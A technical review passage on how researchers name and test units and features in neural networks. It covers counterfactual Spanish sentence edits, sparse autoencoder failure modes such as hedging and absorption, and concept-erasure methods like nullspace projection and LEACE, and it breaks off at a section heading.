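The method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) starts from a neuron rather than a concept, and alters the image to accentuate whatever the neuron encodes. This can suggest concepts that nobody had listed. But a person still has to name the change, and if the altered image has both more fur and more sofa, it is still unclear whether the neuron encodes fur, sofa, or both.

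### Spanish sentences with the gender changed

Text is easier to edit than photographs, but changing one word often means that others have to change too. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, handled this for grammatical gender and number in Spanish. Their program changes a noun's gender or number, then uses the sentence's dependency tree, which records which word each word depends on, to find the articles and adjectives that have to agree with the noun. It changes those too and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

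For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" doesn't change because it depends on "código". A native speaker checked 100 of the program's sentences and accepted 73.

Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict the noun's gender from activations that represent the whole sentence. The probes were more than 90% accurate on ordinary sentences, but accuracy fell to around 60% when the test data also included the counterfactual versions. The probes had apparently relied on the kinds of sentence in which masculine and feminine nouns tend to appear.

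Part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from balancing the genders. In the larger of the two collections of sentences, the portion for training and development has 1,029 masculine nouns and 203 feminine ones, so a probe that always answers "masculine" is right 84% of the time. Adding a counterfactual for every sentence lowers that to 50%. Errors by the editing program matter less. The native speaker rejected about a quarter of the gender edits, and edits make up half of the enlarged data, so bad sentences could account for at most about 12 percentage points of the fall.

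Probes trained on the enlarged data scored well above 60%, but still much lower than the original probes had seemed to. Amini and colleagues conclude that ordinary probing overestimates how well one can predict gender from these activations.

Pairs also give a more stable direction for a concept. One can subtract the activations for the feminine version of each sentence from those for the masculine version and average the differences. In BERT, the averages from the two collections pointed in similar directions. Unpaired comparisons of all the masculine sentences with all the feminine ones depended more on the collection, as one would expect if pairing cancels the accidental correlations in each dataset. Such correlations may also have affected the concept vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on two image collections.

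Many researchers instead write templates and fill in one word. Templates give more control, but the sentences are all alike. When Amini and colleagues built 2,740 pairs from templates, the average direction differed substantially from the one they found with ordinary sentences.

### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

Researchers use language models to write counterfactual text and look for counterexamples to explanations of sparse autoencoder features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Reasoning text also contains many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break down", so a "reasoning" feature may instead detect these phrases.

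For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. These percentages include features whose activation rose by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation, and features that responded to only one of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations that they tested furthest, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large increase, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

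They then used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 features that had not reacted to inserted words.

1. Gemini reads the texts that activate the feature most and proposes what it detects.
2. It writes text without reasoning that fits the proposal. This counts as a counterexample if the activation exceeds half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples.
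3. It paraphrases the reasoning texts so that the reasoning stays the same but the wording changes. This counts if the activation falls below 5% of that maximum.
4. It repeats these steps up to ten times, or until it has three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The two kinds of counterexample correspond to the two discordant cells. If a feature activates on a stock phrase without reasoning, that rules out "reasoning" and "reasoning and phrase" as explanations. If it also does not activate on reasoning without the phrase, that rules out "reasoning or phrase" and leaves only "phrase".

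A search like this shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Gemini might find three exceptions in ten attempts even if a feature's name is right 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. A model could represent reasoning across many features, or a feature could respond to a mixture of reasoning and phrasing.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say that what an edit should keep fixed depends on the claim being tested. A feature for a grammatical property should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word need not. By this standard, the paraphrase test is a fair test of a feature called "reasoning" but not of one called "the word 'wait'". Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests with counterexamples and near misses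 as stronger evidence for a feature's name than accurate predictions on ordinary held-out text.

Other tools automate more of the search. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can insert every token (word or word fragment) in a model's vocabulary into short templates such as "The {token}", record which ones activate a feature, and then change the template or the surrounding text to test a revised explanation. Covering the whole vocabulary makes it harder to miss a trigger word, but a short template cannot reveal a feature that activates only after a paragraph of context.

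### Stimuli on which the candidates disagree

The most useful counterexamples are inputs on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, and one can search for such inputs directly. Golan and colleagues did this to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Networks that recognise handwritten digits with almost perfect accuracy agree on nearly every ordinary digit, so ordinary digits can't show which network best models human vision.

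For two networks A and B, they searched for an image that A classifies as a 7 and not a 3, and B as a 3 and not a 7. If p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present, the score of an image is

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }.

The score is high only if all four numbers are high. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score. People's answers about the finished image cannot agree with both networks, so each answer counts against at least one of them.

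An image designed to make two networks disagree can also be evidence against both as models of human perception. Many images made for pairs of standard classifiers were unrecognizable to people, even though the networks confidently detected different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. In the full experiment, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. A network that models what each digit looks like best predicted their ratings overall, but the standard classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone.

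To use this method on a unit, we would replace the two networks with two models that label the candidate concepts, and the human viewers with the unit. An image that one model labels "pet, not indoors" and the other "indoors, not pet" is a discordant input if either model is right. But the meaningless digits show that a search through all possible images readily finds ones that the models mislabel. It is safer to search a large collection of real photographs, which Golan and colleagues mention as an alternative. A person would still need to check the results, because choosing photographs on which the two models disagree will select many labeling errors.

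### Edits that change a second concept

A counterfactual pair isolates a concept only to the extent that the edit changes nothing else. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* says that a generated counterfactual should ideally modify a single concept, and notes that this can conflict with other desired properties. Image generators are trained on photographs in which concepts are correlated, and they tend to reproduce the correlations. When Erogullari and colleagues added a necktie to a portrait, the edit also added a moustache and glasses.

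Amini and colleagues' program avoids this by following fixed rules, but it has the opposite difficulty. It changes "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to six babies) to "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the man gave birth to six babies). Amini and colleagues leave the context unchanged to break the link between grammar and meaning. But the edit also makes the sentence less plausible, so a unit that responds to surprising text would react to it too.

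Whether a sentence has been edited can itself become a concept correlated with the one being studied. Because most of the Spanish nouns were originally masculine, most of the feminine sentences in the enlarged data are edited. With the counts above, a probe that only detected edited text would get the gender right 84% of the time. This may explain some of the improvement in the retrained probes, but it probably does not explain the directions, since Amini and colleagues got similar ones from a balanced version of the data.

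Two precautions help with all of these cases. The first is to add the concept as often as it is removed, so that half of the originals have it and half do not. The second is to include a null edit, in which the same software reworks the input without changing any of the candidate concepts. If a regenerated picture of a dog in a living room activates the unit much less than the original did, low activation on a generated picture of a dog on a beach is little evidence about which concept the unit responds to.

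### Combinations that cannot exist

Some cells are empty because no possible input belongs in them. Every penguin is a bird, so "penguin" and "bird" can fill only three of the four cells. A sparrow is enough to separate these two names. Separating "penguin" from "penguin and bird" would require an input in the fourth cell, but those two have the same label on every possible input. If a concept is a function from inputs to labels, they are the same concept worded differently, and the empty cell is not a problem.

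This excuse is easy to overuse. If the unit might be detecting a penguin's shape, a plush penguin costing a few dollars can serve as a discordant input, because it has the shape but is not a bird.

Some nouns have only one grammatical gender, so they can't form a counterfactual pair. "Puente", the Spanish word for bridge, is always masculine and has no feminine version to compare it with. Amini and colleagues point out that this violates a condition called positivity, which requires every combination to have some chance of occurring. They therefore changed the gender only of nouns for people and animals, and their results on gender cover only those nouns. One can still compare many masculine objects with many feminine ones and hope that the other differences average out, but that comparison is correlational.

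Some minimal pairs depend on an assumption. "Madre" and "padre" (mother and father) are different words, but Amini and colleagues treat them as two forms of one hypothetical word meaning "parent", so that they differ only in gender. Someone who thinks mothers and fathers differ in other ways, at least in what people write about them, would not accept this as a minimal pair.

### Concepts that cause one another

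Another problem is that changing one concept can change another. In Spanish, a feminine noun requires a feminine article. The edited sentence about the programmer therefore differs from the original in three words, and a unit that detects only "la" would respond to the pair in the same way as a unit that detects feminine nouns. Keeping the article fixed gives the ungrammatical "el programadora", and the unit might react to the error.

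Spanish phrases in which only the noun or only the article changes with gender can supply the missing inputs. The words "mi" (my) and "inteligente" don't change with gender, so "mi programador inteligente" and "mi programadora inteligente" differ only in the noun. The noun "artista" is the same for men and women, so "el artista" and "la artista" differ only in the article. A unit that tracks gender should respond differently to the two phrases in each pair. A unit that tracks only the noun's form should do so only for the first pair, and one that tracks only the article should do so only for the second.

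Pictures can be treated similarly. Adding rain and letting the street get wet tests the two concepts together, while rain over a dry street looks strange. But some photographs show one concept without the other, because the rain has just started or because a cleaning truck has wetted the street in sunshine. When neither concept ever changes without the other, as with sentiment and topic in the example of Joshi and colleagues, no choice of pairs from the same source will separate them.

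### Natural and artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to study vision with photographs or with simple patterns. In 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published opposing articles on the question in the same issue. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue that natural stimuli are vital because the aim is to understand how the brain processes what animals encounter.

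Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, respond to this trend by arguing that correlations within natural scenes make neurons' responses hard to interpret. A neuron that fires at certain parts of a scene may be responding to those parts or to something that usually accompanies them. Correcting for this requires assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. They would keep natural images for exploring poorly understood areas and for testing finished models, and use designed stimuli for everything in between.

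Rust and Movshon support this with research on the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Researchers used bars, gratings and similar patterns to find all the main extensions to the standard model of its neurons. Rust and Movshon add that nobody has shown a response to natural images that contradicts the extended model. However, they also say that nobody can yet fit the whole model to an individual neuron, which weakens this second point.

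There is also evidence in favor of natural stimuli. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* cites studies in which models built from artificial stimuli could not predict responses to natural ones. Natural stimuli also vary more in ways that are irrelevant to the task, as *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* notes for the perception of speed and depth. An explanation that holds despite this variation is more convincing than one tested only on artificial stimuli.

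Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, thinks the two sides are closer than they appear. Deeper in the visual system, many neurons respond to so few patterns that random or simple stimuli almost never activate them, and photographs make it easier to find stimuli that do. But computer-synthesised images can activate these neurons even more strongly than photographs, and they expose errors in models that photographs don't reveal. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* studied models fitted to databases of natural images and likewise found that simple artificial patterns revealed faults in the models and suggested how to correct them.

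Rust and Movshon's argument about correlation applies unchanged to artificial networks, since it doesn't depend on what the neuron is made of. The worry about unnatural stimuli applies too. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet, an early image classifier, 362 simple white shapes on a black background, which neuroscientists had previously shown to monkeys. In the early layers, the shapes produced about as wide a range of activations as photographs did. In the last layers, the range was only a half to a third as wide, and across the whole network 13% of the units did not respond to any of the shapes. If one of these units doesn't respond to a white triangle, we cannot conclude that it never responds to triangles.

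Computer graphics has eased the trade-off between control and realism. The Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, a symposium announcement, notes that researchers can now produce scenes that look like photographs while controlling each property separately. Such scenes can fill every cell of a factorial design without the use of white shapes. They are still not photographs, so a null comparison with real photographs remains necessary.

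Using natural and designed data together is better than using either alone, because natural data can suggest names that nobody would have thought to test, and designed data can separate them. Pospisil and colleagues first used artificial shapes to find units whose responses fitted a simple rule, such as a preference for a sharp corner pointing to the upper left. Then they looked at the photographs that activated these units most. For some units, mainly in the middle layers, the photographs were consistent with a preference for the outlines of objects. If a unit passes only the shape test, its name is well supported for white shapes on black, but how it responds to photographs is still an open question.

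## How much correlation feature-finding methods can tolerate

Controlled stimuli can correct the name of an existing unit, but correlated concepts can also affect the units themselves. Researchers now find many units by training a second model on a network's activations. If pets and rooms usually occur together in the training data, this training may produce a single unit that mixes the two, and neither "pet" nor "room" will be the right name for it. How much correlation this takes depends on the method, and for some methods almost any amount is enough.

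### Sparse autoencoders

Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions without labels. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of f. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, so only a few entries are nonzero on any input. A variant called Top-K drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

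Each entry of f is a feature. The training objective has no term for concepts, so training can produce a feature that mixes two of them if that lowers the total.

### Sentences with adjustable correlation

*From Isolation to Entanglement* measures how features change as two concepts become more correlated. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled "science" and "positive." They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

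The experiment correlated two values, such as "science" and "positive", by including more training sentences that had both. The values stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences. Two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, processed the sentences, and their activations were used to train probes and several kinds of autoencoder.

Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each value of each concept, they took the feature that correlated best with it on the training data, measured that correlation again on the test sentences, and averaged the results. A perfect method scores 1. Mixed features score lower because the test sentences are balanced. For example, a feature active only on positive science sentences has a correlation of 0.52 with "science" on balanced data.

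Probe scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5, as did those of SpADE, an autoencoder that makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. Above 0.5 both fell, but probes still scored higher than every other method until about 0.9, which is a good reason to use a probe when labels for the concept are available. When the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead, probe scores again dropped sharply at 0.9.

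Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs, scored lower than probes at low correlations, but their scores stayed steady as the correlation rose to 1.0. This is surprising because a correlation of 1.0 seems to imply aliasing.

### Learning from differences

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, proved when this method works. Their starting point is that two texts usually differ in fewer concepts than they contain. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three.

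Suppose the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. The difference between two texts' activations is then A times the change in their concepts, and every concept that stays the same cancels out. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences with as few changes as possible on average. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The activations represent concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can be no more of these concepts than activation dimensions.
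- The changes in the data span every possible combination of the varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other varying concept, and the sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.

The first three assumptions are enough to recover the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture. This is not much use for naming the axes, because one axis might measure sentiment plus topic and another topic alone. The fourth assumption and the limit on the number of changes rule out such mixtures, leaving only the order and scale of the axes undetermined.

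Suppose, for example, that a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only topic, and a third change both. The correct axes register an average of 4/3 changes per pair. If we replace the sentiment axis with "sentiment plus topic", that axis registers a change in every pair and the topic axis in two thirds of them, for an average of 5/3. This exceeds the limit of 4/3, so the method rejects the mixture. But if every pair changes both concepts, the correct axes and the mixture both register two changes per pair, so the limit no longer rules out the mixture. Joshi and colleagues describe this case of sentiment and topic in *Position*.

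The fourth assumption concerns which kinds of pair occur, not how often they occur. It can hold even if every pair changes all the varying concepts but one, and it allows strong correlation. The theorem still applies at a correlation of 0.99, although a researcher might need very many pairs before the informative ones had much influence.

The theorem requires concepts to change continuously, which is a harder condition to meet with grammatical concepts. If sentiment and topic could change only by 1 or −1, a rise in one and a fall in the other would cancel, and the mixed axis would show no change even though both concepts had changed. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover concepts that are either present or absent, though Joshi and colleagues point to a weaker, more technical condition that is also sufficient.

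The shift autoencoder experiments are weaker evidence about correlation than they seem. On a dataset labelled "correlated", the shift autoencoder had an MCC of 0.90 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for a publicly available sparse autoencoder. But each pair in that dataset is a job title translated between English and either French or German, so only one of the two varying concepts changes at a time. That makes the dataset easy for a method that learns from differences. On datasets about sycophancy and refusal, the probe did much better than the shift autoencoder, scoring 1.00 against 0.71 on sycophancy and 0.90 against 0.62 on refusal.

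### A correlation of 1.0 with exceptions

The appendix of *From Isolation to Entanglement* resolves the apparent conflict. To correlate "science" with "positive", the researchers raised the share of positive sentences only within science and kept sentiment evenly distributed in the other three domains.

The settings of 0.9 and 1.0 cannot be ordinary correlation coefficients for the whole dataset. They may describe how strictly science implies positive sentiment. If there are 1,200 training sentences, 300 from each domain, and all the science sentences are positive, the other domains still have 300 positive, 300 neutral and 300 negative sentences. A quarter of the data is then positive but not from the science domain, and the ordinary correlation between "science" and "positive" is only 0.58. It would stay below 0.82 even if science sentences became much more common.

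The researchers paired sentences at random, so the data included the pairs the shift autoencoders needed. For example, going from a positive fantasy sentence to a positive science sentence changes the domain but not the sentiment, while going from a negative fantasy sentence to a positive fantasy sentence changes only the sentiment. The result at 1.0 is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it does not show that the method can separate concepts that always change together.

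The same description suggests why the probes failed at this end of the scale. The training data include positive sentences outside science, but every science sentence is positive. A probe for "positive" can therefore use signs of science as extra evidence. In effect it may learn "positive or science", which is wrong for every neutral or negative science sentence in the balanced test. A method that learns from differences can avoid this error if the representation is linear, because the change from positive fantasy to positive science also predicts the representation of neutral science.

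The researchers conclude that with the best method, spurious correlates may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly complete. This is reasonable for two concepts with many thousands of exceptions between them, but less so for a small dataset or one that lacks a whole kind of exception. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison between methods is confounded, because they trained the shift autoencoders on the models' last layer and the other kinds on a middle layer. In pilot runs, however, the other kinds tended to do worse on the last layer.

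### Specific features with wide effects

An MCC below 1 can mean that features mix several concepts or that a concept is spread over several features. To tell these apart, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the features and recorded how important each feature was for each concept.

Disentanglement is 1 if a feature matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. It is 0.5 if the feature matters equally for two of the four concepts. Completeness is 1 if only one feature matters for a concept. The autoencoders had high disentanglement and low completeness, meaning that most features were specific to a single concept but each concept was spread over many features. Adding more features to a probe generally stopped helping much after about ten.

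These scores measure how features respond to inputs. To test the features' effects, the researchers steered with the best feature for each concept value, setting it to five times its highest activation in training. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed, and summarised the changes with two ratios.

- **Selectivity** is the feature's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
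- **Independence** is the same numerator divided by the sum of the effects that the other concepts' features have on this value.

The table gives the averages.

| Autoencoder | Correlation setting | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
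| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. This total somewhat overstates the problem because it covers seven to nine other values, each of which moves on average about 40% as much as the target. That is still a lot for a feature that looked specific to one concept. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average is about 15%.

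Correlation in the training data does not explain most of this. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the selectivity of Top-K features on Pythia but raised it on Gemma, and ReLU features barely changed. A few sample texts give weak evidence of mixing at a correlation of 1.0, where steering tended to change several concepts in the generated text. For the prompt "It has been found that", steering a "positive" feature from this setting made Pythia write about "a high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system".

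When the researchers steered two features at once, the change in log-odds almost exactly equalled the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. This means the side effects also do not come from interactions between features, and each feature moves several concepts by itself. So showing that two features do not interact is no evidence that either one affects only its own concept.

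The researchers chose features that detect a concept in the input, but other features may control it in the output. When they repeated the test with features chosen for their influence on the final-layer probes, the effects were larger but slightly less selective. Five times the normal maximum is also an extreme setting, and the probes may be less reliable on activations so far from those they were trained on. So the results are better evidence about strong steering than about what the features do in ordinary use.

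### Feature hedging

The grammar has only a few concepts, but a language model may represent far more concepts than an autoencoder has features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that even weak correlation then causes the autoencoder's features to mix concepts.

Their simplest experiment uses artificial activations built from two perpendicular directions, A and B, and an autoencoder with a single feature. A is present in 25% of the inputs. When B is equally likely with and without A, the feature learns A alone. When B is present in 20% of the inputs with A and 10% of those without, the feature learns A plus a small amount of B. The correlation between A and B in this case is only 0.13.

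The cause is the squared error, which is lowest when the reconstruction equals the average of the inputs it stands for. Suppose the feature is active exactly when A is present. The average input with A contains 0.2 of B, and the average input without A contains 0.1. The decoder adds a constant to every reconstruction, which can supply the 0.1, and the feature has to supply the difference. Its best direction is therefore

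A + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × B,

which here is A + 0.1B. The bracket is zero only if A and B are independent, so there is no safe level of correlation below which the mixing stops. If B is less common with A than without it, the bracket is negative and the feature subtracts some of B. Chanin and colleagues observed this too.

A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing when the correlation is positive and weak, because a feature that includes some of B also activates on inputs with B alone, which increases the penalty. It does not help when the correlation is negative or when B never occurs without A. With a second feature, the autoencoder recovered A and B perfectly under the same positive and negative correlations. Correlation is therefore harmful here only when the autoencoder has too few features.

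Nobody knows how many features would be enough for a real language model. To measure hedging in one, Chanin and colleagues took a trained autoencoder, added 64 new features and continued training. If an old feature had absorbed part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should shift along the new feature's direction. They compared these shifts with shifts along random directions, and with those in an autoencoder that had the same extra training but no new features. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell steeply as the number of features grew from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero.

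In one case they added a single feature, which came to respond to linked style sheets in web pages. The old feature whose direction lost the largest component along the new one had responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Its earlier name could have described the inputs that activated it almost correctly, even though its direction contained part of another concept.

How well an autoencoder handles correlated features also depends on how many features it can activate at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a toy model in which an average of 11 correlated features were active at once. An autoencoder limited to 11 active features learned all the true ones exactly. With a limit of 18, it still learned many correctly, but with a limit of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture of true ones. The right limit for a real network is unknown.

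### Feature absorption

More features reduce hedging but make another problem worse. Suppose one feature stands for cities in the United States and another for New York. Both should be active on a sentence about New York, but the sparsity penalty increases with each active feature. Training can lower the penalty without worsening the reconstruction by including "US city" in the New York feature's direction and turning the general feature off whenever New York appears.

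*A is for Absorption* (2024) named this effect and studied it with a spelling task, in which features should indicate a word's first letter. Many features seemed to do this but failed to activate on some words starting with their letter. On those words, a feature for the specific word carried the information. No autoencoder in the comparison matched a linear probe, and tuning the settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, counts such failures only on words where a probe identifies the letter correctly, so that the autoencoder is not penalized for information the network lacks.

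Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The resulting feature follows a rule such as "US city, unless it is New York or Detroit". Sparse autoencoders have a reason to learn this rule, even though it looks contrived. The name "US city" may still score very well on a random sample.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few features to reconstruct the input without the rest, which forces them to stay general. But those first few features amount to a very narrow autoencoder, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with equally common specific concepts, weighting the two parts of the training objective made the errors almost cancel. When the specific concepts differed in frequency,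 no single weight worked for all of them.

### Failures without correlation

To tell whether correlation caused a poor feature, one has to know how the method performs without correlation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on synthetic activations whose true features were independent. Three of four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. On real language models, autoencoders with some components frozen at random values did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, including interpretability and probing.

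*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes correlation and hierarchy. Its synthetic data have 16,384 known features, 10,880 of them in hierarchies. It recommends autoencoders with only 4,096 features, because real autoencoders probably also have fewer features than their data. None of the five kinds of autoencoder trained on the data recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders came closest despite poor reconstructions, so a low reconstruction error is not a reliable sign that an autoencoder's features correspond to separate concepts.

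The synthetic activations are built as sums of feature directions, which is the structure sparse autoencoders were designed for. Real activations may not fit this structure as well. Researchers can vary the correlation in the synthetic data while keeping the number of features and their frequencies fixed, so they can measure how many of an autoencoder's errors correlation causes. They cannot do this directly in a real language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

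## Removing a correlated concept from the activations

Even a correctly named unit may have no influence on the network's output. To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can remove the concept from the network's activations and see if the output changes. But they have to use labelled data to work out what to remove. If "pet" and "indoors" nearly always occur together in that data, an attempt to remove "pet" can also remove "indoors".

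### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave this test its name. They took BERT's final activation for each word, removed a grammatical property from it, and passed the result to the part of the network that predicts the word. A fall in accuracy suggests that the network was using the property. They removed each property with a method called iterative nullspace projection:

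1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the probe's weights, so that the probe's prediction is the same for every input.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

If a property has many possible labels, each round removes several directions. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows four of their six properties. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and its word accuracy was 94% before any removal.

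| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could decode where a phrase starts, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance, so BERT apparently doesn't use it at this stage. The result for grammatical role means little because the removal left almost nothing of the activations. The evidence for part of speech is better, partly because removing it caused the expected kind of error. In a version of the test where BERT had to guess hidden words, Elazar and colleagues looked at 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. BERT guessed a noun or verb for 200 of them before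 the removal and for 3,982 after it.

A second control gave BERT back the correct labels for the removed concept and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had also destroyed other information. This control can miss damage to a correlated concept. If removing "pet" also destroys "indoors", and the two labels agree on 99% of inputs, giving back the "pet" label also restores most of the information about "indoors".

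### Directions 30 degrees apart

Two concepts can interfere because their directions overlap or because their labels are correlated. In an example with overlap alone, concepts A and B have uncorrelated labels, each equal to 1 (present) or −1 (absent). The activation is A times the vector (1, 0) plus B times the vector (0.87, 0.5), which is 30 degrees from the first.

Projecting out A's direction sets the first coordinate to zero. This removes A, but it also shortens B's vector to (0, 0.5), half its original length. In general, if the angle between the two directions is θ, the fraction of B's length that remains is sin θ. Later layers that use B may then have a weaker signal against the same noise. If the network does worse, the cause could be the loss of A or the damage to B.

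Nullspace projection does even more damage in this example. The best probe for A has weights at right angles to B's vector, so B cannot affect its prediction. Removing that direction leaves only the part of each activation along B's vector. A's vector keeps 87% of its length there, and a second probe can still predict A with 75% accuracy. Removing the second probe's direction leaves nothing, so B is removed too.

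*LEACE* (2023) introduced a better method, least-squares concept erasure, usually known by the paper's title. It relies on a theorem: linear probes cannot beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same with the concept as without it. LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. This is called whitening.
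2. Find each activation's component along the line between the two averages.
3. Convert this component back to the original scale and subtract it from the original activation.

In the example, whitening puts the two vectors at right angles because the labels of A and B are uncorrelated. LEACE therefore removes A completely and leaves B's vector at full length. Noise in the activations makes the separation imperfect, but a good method can still avoid much of the damage from overlapping directions.

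The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about a real network. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, intervening on one layer at a time. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only mild effects up to layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Correlated labels

Now suppose that the two vectors are at right angles, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, but the labels agree on 90% of inputs, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The average activation is (1, 0.8) when A is present and (−1, −0.8) when it is absent. The line between these averages is tilted 39 degrees from A's vector towards B's, even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

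To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces the second coordinate, B, with B − 0.8A. On the 90% of inputs where the labels agree, the size of this coordinate falls from 1 to 0.2. A network that used only B could then make more mistakes, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it used A. If A and B were aliased, the coordinate would be B − A, which is zero on every input.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a general formula for this tilt. The covariance between the activations h and concept A, which determines what LEACE removes, is

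Cov(h, A) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of inputs with B, and the subscripts 1 and 0 refer to inputs with and without B. Within each group, c is the covariance between h and A, r is the share of inputs with A, and m is the average activation. The last term points from the average activation without B to the average with B. It is zero if A is equally common with and without B, and otherwise it grows with the association between A and B.

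A probe's weights can tilt as well. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both coordinates, a least-squares probe for A also uses B's coordinate as evidence, and its weights tilt about 30 degrees towards B. Suppose a network bases its answer only on the sign of B's coordinate. One round of nullspace projection meant to remove A lowers the network's accuracy from 84% to 67%. With uncorrelated labels, the probe's weights would not tilt and the accuracy would stay at 84%.

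### Probes that tilt without needing to

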